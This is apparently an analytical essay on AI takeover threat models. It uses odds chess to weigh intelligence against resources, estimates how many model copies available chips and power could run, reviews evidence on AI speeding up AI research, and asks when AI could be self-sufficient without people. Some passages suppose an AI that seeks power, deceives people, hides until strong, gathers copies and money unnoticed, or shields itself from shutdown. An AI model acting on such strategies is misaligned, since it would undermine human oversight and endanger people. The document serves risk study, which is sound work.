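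One of the toy model's generous assumptions is that skill at a task and skill at pleasing the grader are separate, so learning one doesn't help with the other. But a real reward-seeker still has to know how to program. One commenter objects that if thinking about the grader takes effort and adds nothing to ordinary skill, training should favour the skill alone. Another points out that arithmetic also carries over widely and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Developers want varied training because it should favour any general method that earns reward, and that would include careful checking as much as a fixation on graders.

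A footnote in *Physics of RL* names instrumental power-seeking as another pattern that training could favour if it helped in enough environments. Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is best for most goals in many environments. Under a model of training dynamics, a system might acquire that habit without anyone choosing it as a goal.

The strength of the link depends on the training tasks. A model solving a short coding problem with fixed tools has almost no power to gain. A simulated business or a game of Diplomacy rewards gathering money, territory or allies, and training a model on hundreds of such tasks would reward the same habit each time. The habit might still not carry over to new tasks, just as skills learned from a single game often didn't.

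Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one model on one, ten or a hundred environments in which spare resources help, using the same amount of computation for each copy. They could then put each copy in a new environment where gathering resources lowers its score. A copy that soon stopped would have learned to gather resources as a method of scoring well. If copies with more varied training kept gathering for longer, even after seeing their scores fall, that would be much better evidence of a motive than anything a model does when prompted to win.

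## Chess at odds: how much skill makes up for missing resources

An AI system that sought power would probably start with far fewer resources than the people who might oppose it. One way to study such a contest is odds chess, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A parent who gives a child "queen odds", for example, removes their own queen before the first move.

Odds chess is a convenient model of high skill with few resources because players can put numbers on both. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so each side normally starts with 39 points besides the king. The Elo rating measures skill. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, that player's expected share of the points, with a draw worth half a win, is:

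expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Chess masters are rated about 2,200, and Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, is rated about 2,850.

### An amateur with an extra queen

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how large a handicap he needed to beat the chess engine Stockfish 14. He put his own rating at about 1,100 and Stockfish's at 3,549. Without a handicap, the Elo formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning.

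| Stockfish plays without | titotal's lead in material | titotal's results |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 30% | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | 18% | Won about half |
| A rook | 14% | Won about 2%, or one game in roughly 50 |

The figure for two bishops is the least certain, because he describes only four games. He also tried a few games against Stockfish without a knight and lost them all.

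His method was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could. With an extra queen, he started with 39 points against 30. If both sides then lost all their knights and bishops, he would have 27 against 18, so his lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because rooks usually stay in the corner until late in the game. Stockfish therefore played the opening on nearly equal terms, and it had usually won back most of the material before the extra rook came into play.

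titotal was replying to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster, and argued that nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. titotal's answer is that an amateur can, given an extra queen. If people discovered a rogue AI early, it might be far more intelligent than they were, but they would have far more resources, and he doesn't think it obvious that the AI would win. He adds that people might also beat it with the help of a less intelligent AI that they could control.

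titotal doesn't claim to know what would count as a queen in such a conflict. Resources also do more for people who know how to use them. He quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master (the title below grandmaster) but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. As a child, titotal often lost to his father even with an extra queen.

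### Programs that allow for human mistakes

Stockfish turned out to be a poor guide to how much skill can make up for missing pieces. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will find the best replies, which makes sense when the position is level. When Stockfish is a queen down, every move loses against the best replies, so this assumption gives it little basis for choosing a move that sets a difficult trap over one that lets the opponent win easily.

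Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's methods, has the same weakness in its ordinary search. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) changes how the search treats the opponent's moves. The modified search first explores the opponent's replies in the usual way. After a small, fixed number of tries, it freezes the share of tries that each reply has received and keeps sampling replies in those proportions, even if one turns out to refute Leela's plan. The simulated opponent therefore keeps making mistakes that a deeper search would avoid.

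Suppose Leela is evaluating a trap, and in its first ten tries the opponent plays a natural-looking reply seven times and the correct reply three times. Leela would have a 60% chance of winning after the natural reply and 5% after the correct one. If the search keeps those proportions fixed, it values the trap at 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 5% = 43.5%. An ordinary search would soon send nearly all its tries to the correct reply, value the trap at close to 5%, and instead choose a quiet move that gave Leela a 10% chance whatever the opponent did.

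Joshi had both searches play without a queen against the same opponent. The table gives their win rates.

| Positions searched per move | Ordinary search | Search with frozen replies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more computation made the ordinary search play worse, because it planned for a much stronger opponent than the real one. The new search also raised Leela's rating against people online by about 150 points.

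Leela's neural network needed changes too. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the ordinary network played badly with pieces missing, especially bishops, which it seemed to "hallucinate" back onto the board. The developers' first remedy was a setting called contempt. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler's *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* explains that the user enters how much weaker the opponent is, and Leela looks for sharper play to match.

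Training networks for odds play worked better. Kaufman reports in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that volunteers used between 100,000 and 500,000 games to train each odds network. In these games, one version of Leela played with a piece missing against a network that imitated human play. The two never swapped colours, so the new network learned to predict handicapped play from one side and human-like play from the other.

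### Grandmasters against Leela

Before these networks existed, grandmasters usually beat the best programs at knight odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that an earlier program, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. In an unofficial match at the same pace, the first specialised version of Leela won 14 games against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, drew 2 and lost 2.

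Later results depended heavily on how long the human had to think. Awonder Liang's results come from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Joel Benjamin's and Fabiano Caruana's from the forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), and Hikaru Nakamura's from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*. Blitz here means three minutes per player for the whole game, plus two seconds per move.

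| Grandmaster | Leela plays without | Pace | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenderman | A knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 83% |
| Liang | A knight | Blitz | 80% |
| Liang | A knight | Slower games | 38% |
| Caruana | A knight | Blitz | 94% |
| Benjamin | A knight | Classical (slow) | 44% |
| Nakamura | A knight | Blitz | 88% |
| Nakamura | A rook | Blitz | 68% |

Liang played only four of the slower games, so his 38% is a rough figure. But Caruana, then ranked second in the world, lost his blitz match the day after Benjamin, a much lower-rated player, won his slower match.

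In very fast games, a strong player with an extra queen can still lose to a chess engine. Leela, playing without its queen, won 338 games, drew 50 and lost 58 against players with online ratings above 3,000, with each side given one minute for the whole game.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a March 2026 contest in which Leela played without its queen and its opponents without one knight. The prize was $300 for the first strong titled player to win a 30-game blitz match. In about the first 300 games against grandmasters and international masters, Leela scored more than 86%. The organisers then allowed an extra second per move, and several grandmasters still failed. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, won the prize. He lost overall on his first day but finished ahead by 20 points to 14.

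These results badly weaken the numerical part of titotal's argument. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem*, by December 2025 a person needed to be close to international master strength to break even in blitz against Leela playing without a queen. An amateur rated 1,100 would have almost no chance. titotal's nine wins were due partly to the extra queen and partly to Stockfish being poorly suited to playing at odds.

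His more general claim, that some handicaps are too large for any amount of skill to overcome, still stands. A player with an extra queen who makes no serious mistakes will beat any opponent. Leela has become much better at causing its opponents to make mistakes, so the handicap needed to stop it depends on how often they make them.

### What time to think is worth

The chess programmer Christopher Whittington objected in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) that blitz proves nothing because people make silly errors at that speed. He asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman, who runs and tunes the odds programs, replied that Leela's performance would fall by several hundred rating points in long games. He added that it is hard to recruit strong players for long games and harder to detect secret computer help in them.

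The match in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025 is the best test so far. Nineteen strong players had 90 minutes each per game, plus 30 seconds per move. Prize money for wins and draws gave them reason to try hard, and most gathered at a chess club, where they had little opportunity to cheat. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card. It played 31 games without a rook against players with an average rating of 2,166, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5.

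In blitz, also without a rook, it had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2,714. The raw scores look similar, but the opponents were far apart in strength. Turning the Elo formula round makes the results comparable. If a player scores a share s of the points, the rating lead that would predict that score is:

D = 400 × log₁₀(s ÷ (1 − s))

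Adding D to the opponents' average rating gives what chess players call a performance rating.

| | Slow games | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| Leela's points | 18 + 8 ÷ 2 = 22 out of 31 | 39 + 11 ÷ 2 = 44.5 out of 59 |
| Share of the points | 71.0% | 75.4% |
| Rating lead D | 155 | 195 |
| Opponents' average rating | 2,166 | 2,714 |
| Performance rating | 2,321 | 2,909 |

The performance ratings differ by 588 points. Leela moved quickly in both sets of games, so most of the difference should come from the extra time its opponents had in the slow ones. Kaufman uses this difference to estimate that slow play is worth about 600 points to a strong human at rook odds. The usual estimate for chess without odds is about 500, and he suggests that odds make time more valuable.

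The data are too limited to establish that last point. Twelve of the 17 players who faced Leela without a rook were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. If these players were underrated, Leela's true performance in the slow games was higher and the gap smaller. Against the nine titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2,417, which would cut the gap to 492.

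In 2024 Leela's developers estimated that each point of material changed its performance by about 70 rating points, counting a rook as 4.6 points and a queen as 9. By that estimate, starting without a queen instead of without a rook lowers Leela's performance by about 310 rating points, considerably less than either figure for the drop when its opponents had time to think.

Even with that time, the players in Jerusalem had to play very precisely to win. Lichess, the website that hosted the games, scores accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97%, and some players lost with 90–92%. The winners generally simplified the position until their extra material decided the game, as titotal had done against Stockfish. Kaufman estimates that a player rated about 2,400 would break even with Leela at rook odds in slow games, so the best grandmasters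 should still win such a match.

### How far the comparison goes

Both chess players can see the whole board and know from the first move that they are playing. An AI system seeking power, however, could gather money, supporters or copies of itself before anyone noticed. One commenter on titotal's essay objects that an AI planning to deceive people would not reveal itself at its weakest, so detecting it early would itself be a contest of wits. But if people did catch it early, its handicap could be much worse than a missing queen. titotal imagines the world's armies combined against a system that still needs people for its electricity and servers, and writes that it is "somewhat hard to outthink a missile". The size of the system's initial handicap therefore depends heavily on when people find out.

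Chess doesn't allow new technology or recruited allies, both of which would let a skilled system reduce its handicap during a real conflict. titotal accepts that these, like secret information, favour the more intelligent side. Counting soldiers, factories or data centres could also overstate the defenders' resources, because the people who run them might be deceived or bribed.

Time to think could favour either side. In Jerusalem, the rules guaranteed every player at least 90 minutes, whatever Leela did. Outside chess, a fast system could set the pace, as Mazarr expects AI strategists to do, and conditions would be closer to blitz. Defenders may be able to gain time by disconnecting computers or freezing bank accounts, but only if they know which ones to target. Such measures would also simplify the situation, and in chess simplification helped the side with more material.

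The odds networks also practiced against networks that accurately imitated human players. Nobody has a comparably accurate imitation of a security agency that knows it is under attack. People also learn from repeated contests. Xiong won only after a losing first day, and he said many earlier one-minute games against Leela without its queen had helped him. Defenders might not get a second attempt against a real takeover.

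The biggest advantage the human players lacked in these matches was computer help, which the organisers banned. An amateur who had an extra queen and let an ordinary chess program choose the moves would beat Leela almost every time, even if the program were much weaker than Leela, because it would rarely make the errors Leela needs to win. As Barak and Edelman point out, people facing a hostile AI would have AI too, but unlike a chess program, it might not serve their interests.

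## Running many copies of a model: limits set by chips, memory and power

A trained model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available computers can handle. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. He sets aside why they would want to, and assumes the copies would work together.

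### Karnofsky's calculation

The argument depends on training a model being much more expensive than running it. Karnofsky takes his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computation a human-level system might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. He assumes that training the first such system takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second:

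10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 320 million years

The computation used to train the model could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is around 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Karnofsky expects the number to grow from there, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

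Both inputs are very uncertain. The figure for running a copy is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Takahashi (2023), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, estimates that the human brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second, and substituting that figure without changing the other input would cut the number of copies to about 3 million. Karnofsky notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own do.

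Today's language models do roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter they use. Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, has about a trillion parameters but uses only about 32 billion for any one token. At 50 tokens per second, which is faster than people read, a copy needs 2 × 32 billion × 50 = 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP per second. Suppose training a leading model takes 10^27 FLOP, which roughly fits the recent trend.

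| Assumptions | Training (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Years of running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| Smaller training run | 10^27 | 10^14 | 320,000 |
| Smaller training run, Kimi-sized model | 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^12 | 10 million |

The last row is probably too high, because a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train would take more compute to run than Kimi. The estimate also counts only arithmetic, and memory often runs out first.

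### How memory limits the number of copies

A trillion parameters stored at half a byte each take up 500 GB. An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the parameters alone need seven chips.

Operators run many copies of a model from one set of parameters, because giving every copy its own seven chips would be very wasteful. To produce a token, the chips have to read parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. When copies share parameters, each reading serves all of them. Each copy still needs its own working memory, which grows with the amount of text it keeps track of.

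Suppose an operator uses chips in groups of eight. Each group has 640 GB of memory, with 140 GB left after loading the model's parameters. If each copy needs 1 GB of working memory, the group can run 140 copies, or 17.5 per chip. A million chips could then run 17.5 million copies, if each chip can produce 875 tokens per second across its copies. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Result for a million chips |
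|---|---|
| None | 17.5 million copies |
| Half the chips are doing something else | 8.75 million copies |
| Each copy needs 10 GB of working memory | 1.75 million copies |
| Each copy needs its own set of parameters | 125,000 copies |
| It takes ten copies to do one person's job | Equivalent to 1.75 million workers |
| Each copy does one person's job, but for 168 hours a week instead of 40 | Equivalent to 73.5 million workers |

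Sharing parameters makes the biggest difference, a factor of 140, and operators can almost certainly do it. The number of copies needed to replace a worker is much less certain, and for some jobs no number would be enough. None of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for employees, and more copies of one model would tend to share its blind spots, as Anthropic's AI shopkeeper and AI chief executive did. Extra copies help most when the work divides into parts that a computer can check, such as searching for flaws in software.

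Using the same assumptions, we can estimate how many copies of a model could run on the chips that trained it. An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations per second. If chips achieve 40% of that in training, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 290,000 H100s. Those chips could run about 5 million copies, roughly a sixtieth of Karnofsky's number.

Running 300 million copies would take about 17 million chips, or 171 million if each copy needed 10 GB. No complete public count of the world's AI chips exists, but companies have bought millions, so the lower figure is conceivable. However, most of those chips are already in use.

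### Why large clusters are few and easy to see

If each chip needs 1 kilowatt, including cooling, 17 million chips would need 17 gigawatts. A typical power plant supplies about one gigawatt, according to Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). The essay disputes a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicted that the most advanced models would run on 10 gigawatts by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 gigawatts by 2030. The essay argues that nobody can quickly expand production of one advanced product without also expanding production of every component. Plans also need approval, and the physics laboratory CERN spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider.

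Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* extrapolates more readily. It finds that clusters would need gigawatts of power if the current trend continues, and that arguments that a slowdown is approaching are often unconvincing. Even so, few organisations can build on this scale. Google's chief executive told analysts that the company would remain "supply constrained" throughout 2026, according to *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026). The Next Web reports that DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, admitted that revenue from AI does not sustain the spending on it.

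A site that uses as much electricity as a power plant produces is hard to overlook, which gives governments and owners some control. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the few sites with most of the servers, but thinks a large population of AI systems would probably find a way to protect itself. His calculation doesn't support that claim, because it covers only how many copies some computers could run, not who controls the computers.

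This limit weakens as models need less computing to run. On the assumptions above, a million copies need about 57,000 chips and 57 megawatts. If each copy needed a tenth as much computing, they would need about 5,700 chips and less than 6 megawatts, and watching only the largest sites would reveal much less about what AI systems were doing. But defenders could also run more copies. The computing needed for a whole task may fall more slowly than the computing needed for each token, because newer models often write much more before they answer.

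### Can better software remove the limit?

If AI systems could keep improving their own software, a fixed number of chips might run ever more copies or ever more capable ones. Barak and Edelman's third claim is that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the data and computation used to train it, may limit this improvement. If a given amount of hardware can achieve only so much, rewriting the software will bring diminishing returns. They add that if scale matters far more than better algorithms, a system would improve itself mainly by acquiring resources.

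Suppose a model's error rate falls by 20% each time its developers use ten times as much computation. Halving the error rate would take about 1,300 times as much. But a scaling law like this describes only one training method. A better method can reach the same error rate with less computation, and we can't tell from the old method's scaling law how many better methods remain to be found.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, examines how quickly self-improvement could go, starting from a formula of Bostrom's:

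growth in intelligence = effort put into improvement ÷ difficulty of improvement

If a system's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially when the difficulty of further improvement stays constant, but only linearly when the difficulty rises just as fast. For example, a system that starts at 1 and grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously, reaches 148 after 50 years, but only 6 if the difficulty rises in proportion to its intelligence. Difficulty might rise because the easiest improvements come first.

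Benthall then considers prediction, which most plans require. A system that learns from evidence starts with a prior, meaning how likely it thinks each explanation is before it sees the evidence, and then updates it. He lists four ways to predict better:

- Calculate the update more accurately. A perfect calculation is the limit.
- Calculate it faster. The hardware sets the limit.
- Start from a better prior. A system can't do this by reasoning alone, since the prior is whatever it believed before it had evidence.
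- Get better data. This has no fixed limit, but the system has to interact with the world.

Benthall argues that a system that rewrote only its own code would eventually need faster hardware or more data, but doesn't establish how soon. Existing systems may be so far from calculating perfectly that software could improve them enormously before then. The need for data also varies by field. AlphaZero produced its own data through self-play, and a program that writes code can test that code, but a system predicting how a particular parliament will react to a threat has no such source.

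Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that an AI might not want to build a stronger one. In his model, an AI wants only to make paperclips, and the strong can take whatever the weak have. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialised AIs with goals of their own, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than the paperclip maker and take its resources too. The paperclip maker would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still create research AIs, because they can't take anything from it.

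An AI could try to avoid the problem by giving the specialist the goal of handing over its gains. Gans replies that the specialist might keep accumulating power because it could never be certain it had enough. He admits that his result fails if an AI can improve itself while keeping its original goal, and he leaves open whether it can. The result also gives little reason to expect an AI to avoid copying itself, since copies that shared its goal would have no conflict with it. For now, people, not the current model, decide whether to train a more powerful one.

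### Evidence from Anthropic and Google

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct test so far of whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates, which compare recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

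| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace ÷ earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its old level without AI's help. METR also says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training.

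METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. This is evidence against the strongest reading of Barak and Edelman's claim, that hardware determines the rate of progress and better software adds little. But Anthropic's computing power was still growing, so the finding doesn't show how far software could improve on a fixed set of chips. To find out, researchers would have to hold the hardware constant, including the chips used for experiments, and measure how long progress continued.

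Bottlenecks could also stop the speed-up from continuing. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, analyses how much research gains from faster coding when it also needs work that AI has not sped up. If coding and other work each take half of a researcher's time, and each is useless without the other, even instant coding can only double the output. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

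By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research, though AI was automating some parts of the work. Yet in late November DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

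The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, because AI can do a lot of the work without making the whole process much faster. Google may also have changed in the meantime, or Anthropic may be using AI more effectively. Another reason for caution is that companies have a commercial interest in emphasising self-improvement, which Sekhon said was becoming a key part of the case for investing in AI.

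Some of the apparent speed-up may have begun earlier. Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures, starting around the time models began to reason at length before answering. Progress among these reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as among other models. METR's comparison period probably spans this change, so its average may understate how fast progress already was by October 2025.

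A doubled pace also isn't an explosion unless each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Benthall's exponential and linear curves separate only in that case, and they can look much alike at the start. Cotra (2026) warns in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a 2025 pilot study, the median probability of a threefold speed-up in the growth of effective computation by 2029 was 20% among experts and 8% among forecasters with strong records. METR's measure is different, but a doubling by late 2026 makes those probabilities look low.

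### How far chips are from the physical limits

Even perfect software would need energy, because erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as the Landauer limit. Takahashi cites a 2017 figure of about 10^−17 joules for a single switch in a computer chip, about 3,500 times the limit.

A whole arithmetic operation uses many switches and moves data. A chip that draws 1 kilowatt, including cooling, and does 10^15 operations per second uses 10^−12 joules for each. If each operation erased 100 bits, the physical minimum would be about 3 × 10^−19 joules, so the chip would be using about 3 million times the minimum. By Takahashi's figures, the brain uses about 10^−15 joules per calculation, a thousandth of the chip's figure, though a calculation in the brain may not be equivalent to one on a chip. He concludes that physics doesn't rule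 out an ordinary device that computes as much as a brain, but that going far beyond human performance on conventional computers would take a lot of energy. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less than the minimum, but nobody knows when they might be practical.

Heat is a more immediate problem. Nearly all the electricity a cluster uses turns into heat. Carrying away a gigawatt of it with water that warms by 10°C would take a flow of about 24 tonnes per second.

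The speed of light limits how quickly distant copies can act together. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to travel 20,000 kilometres, halfway round the world. Sending a message that far and getting a reply therefore takes longer than the brain's response time, which Takahashi puts at about 100 milliseconds. Copies on different continents have to wait for one another or act on slightly old information. This delay would matter in a contest between computers, but it would hardly slow a network competing with a government that takes a week to agree on a policy.

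The advantage from more computation may also grow more slowly than the number of chips. Takahashi notes that the work needed to solve many problems grows much faster than the size of the problems. If looking one step further ahead multiplies the possibilities by ten, a system with a thousand times as many chips as its rival can look only three steps further. He therefore expects a system would need an overwhelming lead in computing power to be sure of staying ahead of its rivals. However, a lucky temporary lead might become permanent if the system used it quickly enough.

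Physics thus leaves room for chips to become far more efficient, but software alone can't achieve this. Takahashi points out that developing new hardware requires physical experiments, which take as long as the processes they study, and that simulating the underlying physics in detail is generally even slower. The factories that then make the chips still depend on people.

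## Self-sufficient AI: how long machines will need people

An AI system that got rid of the people who run its power plants and chip factories would have to do their work itself. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed a milestone for when AI could do so. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human had suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and everything they run on, such as chips, power plants, factories and robots.

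The milestone depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. A system might know how to maintain a power grid but still need human crews because there were too few robots to do the repairs. Cotra expects only a short gap between AI having the skills and having the machines to use them. She thinks AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay them by more than a couple of years.

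### The work that people do now

If everyone died tonight, AI systems would have to take over at least seven kinds of work:

1. Power: keep the plants and lines running, and later build new ones.
2. Cooling: maintain the pumps and chillers that carry heat away from the chips.
3. Repair: replace failed chips, cables and motors, including those in the repair robots.
4. Mining: dig up raw materials, such as the very pure quartz that becomes silicon wafers.
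5. Chip factories: etch the wafers into chips, and maintain and replace the machines that do it.
6. Robots: build enough of them to do all this work.
7. Transport: move materials and parts between sites that are often on different continents.

More efficient software could let the population of AI systems grow for a while on the same chips, but further growth would need more mines and factories. To keep growing for centuries, the AI systems would also have to do new science to replace materials and power sources as they ran short.

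Some of this work is employing more people. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Goldman Sachs expects the power industry to need about 760,000 more workers by 2030, including 207,000 in specialised jobs that take three to four years of training. *GenAI’s Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the US think tank CSIS, adds that wiring and cooling a data centre requires electricians, pipefitters and other skilled trades. But these figures are weak evidence about self-sufficiency, because many of the new workers will work in construction, and a finished power line needs far fewer people than one being built.

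### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debated that forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026). Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of such a population within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

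Lee's scepticism comes from watching simpler robots spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw Starship's delivery robots, which are boxes on wheels, carrying lunches around a university. He wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doesn't think the hardware needed a major breakthrough.

#### Hands

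Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but Cotra and Lee agree that these robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects the main problem is software, in which case better AI could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind human ones. A human hand, for example, is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it.

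The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues Lee's side in detail in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*. Engineers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but none strong and durable enough for industrial work, so the usual robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Brooks also criticises companies for training robots on videos of people's hands, because videos don't record touch. His colleague Benjie Holson estimates that robots trained on human demonstrations are accurate to about 1–3 centimetres. That is enough to fold towels, but not for most work on small parts.

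Touch sensors for robot hands are improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, but it also reports Brooks's prediction that practical robot hands will remain well behind human ones for at least another decade.

Robots may not need hands that good. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. Lee himself says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines, for instance with bigger knobs. The redesign would take time, but the fact that it is possible weakens the objection about hands.

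Operating a robot remotely can test whether its body or its software is the problem. If a skilled person can do a job through the robot's cameras and hands, the body is good enough for that job. Today's robots would probably fail this test for many jobs. Holson notes that operators can't feel the forces on a robot's wrists and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. Better controls would fix some of those failures without any change to the robot.

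#### Reliability and repair

Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repair after a few days. According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, whereas factory shifts last eight to 12. Replaceable packs could solve the problem of short battery life, but worn-out joints are harder to deal with.

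Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. Lee imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. At $30 an hour, that robot would do $5,040 of work in the 168 hours between breakdowns, or about $2,500 if it spent half its time charging. Its owner would lose money if each repair cost more than that.

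Without people, robots would also have to repair one another. If every hour of robot work caused 30 minutes of repairs, robots would spend half their working hours on repairs. If it caused an hour or more, they would have no time for anything else, and their population would shrink.

#### Unwritten knowledge in chip factories

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. His reason is that thousands of people in Taiwan know things that no textbook contains, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning.

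Cotra replies that companies could train AI on this knowledge while the experts are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. She adds that future AI might learn quickly enough to work it out from textbooks and trial and error, doing the job badly at first.

Lee doubts that the profit would be so large, since replacing the staff might not make a factory produce chips any faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that a shortage of experts may be what limits expansion. If so, companies have a strong reason to get those experts' knowledge into AI systems. Lee's thought experiment is therefore better evidence about a sudden disaster this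 year than about a decade of gradual automation.

#### One general robot or many special ones

Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to a factory floor, because they cost less and last longer than humanoids. The machine would do 95% to 99% of a job, and a person would do the rest, such as carrying parts to the arm or unloading a self-driving truck. Companies would then expand by adding both machines and people.

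Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the same course as that of mental work. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised programs, but language models later learned coding, conversation and essay writing together from very broad training. She thinks general-purpose robots could learn the remaining physical tasks in the same way.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that a few unautomated tasks would slow growth only a little. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. Using US government data on 402 industries, he estimates that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The estimate assumes AI that can do all human mental work, and he says current systems are not close to that.

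Binder's argument is about growth and doesn't show that AI could survive without people. An economy that is 95% automated could become enormous and still stop within days if nobody did the other 5%. Lee's example of the truck-unloader is therefore more relevant to self-sufficiency than any growth rate.

#### Routes that need few robots

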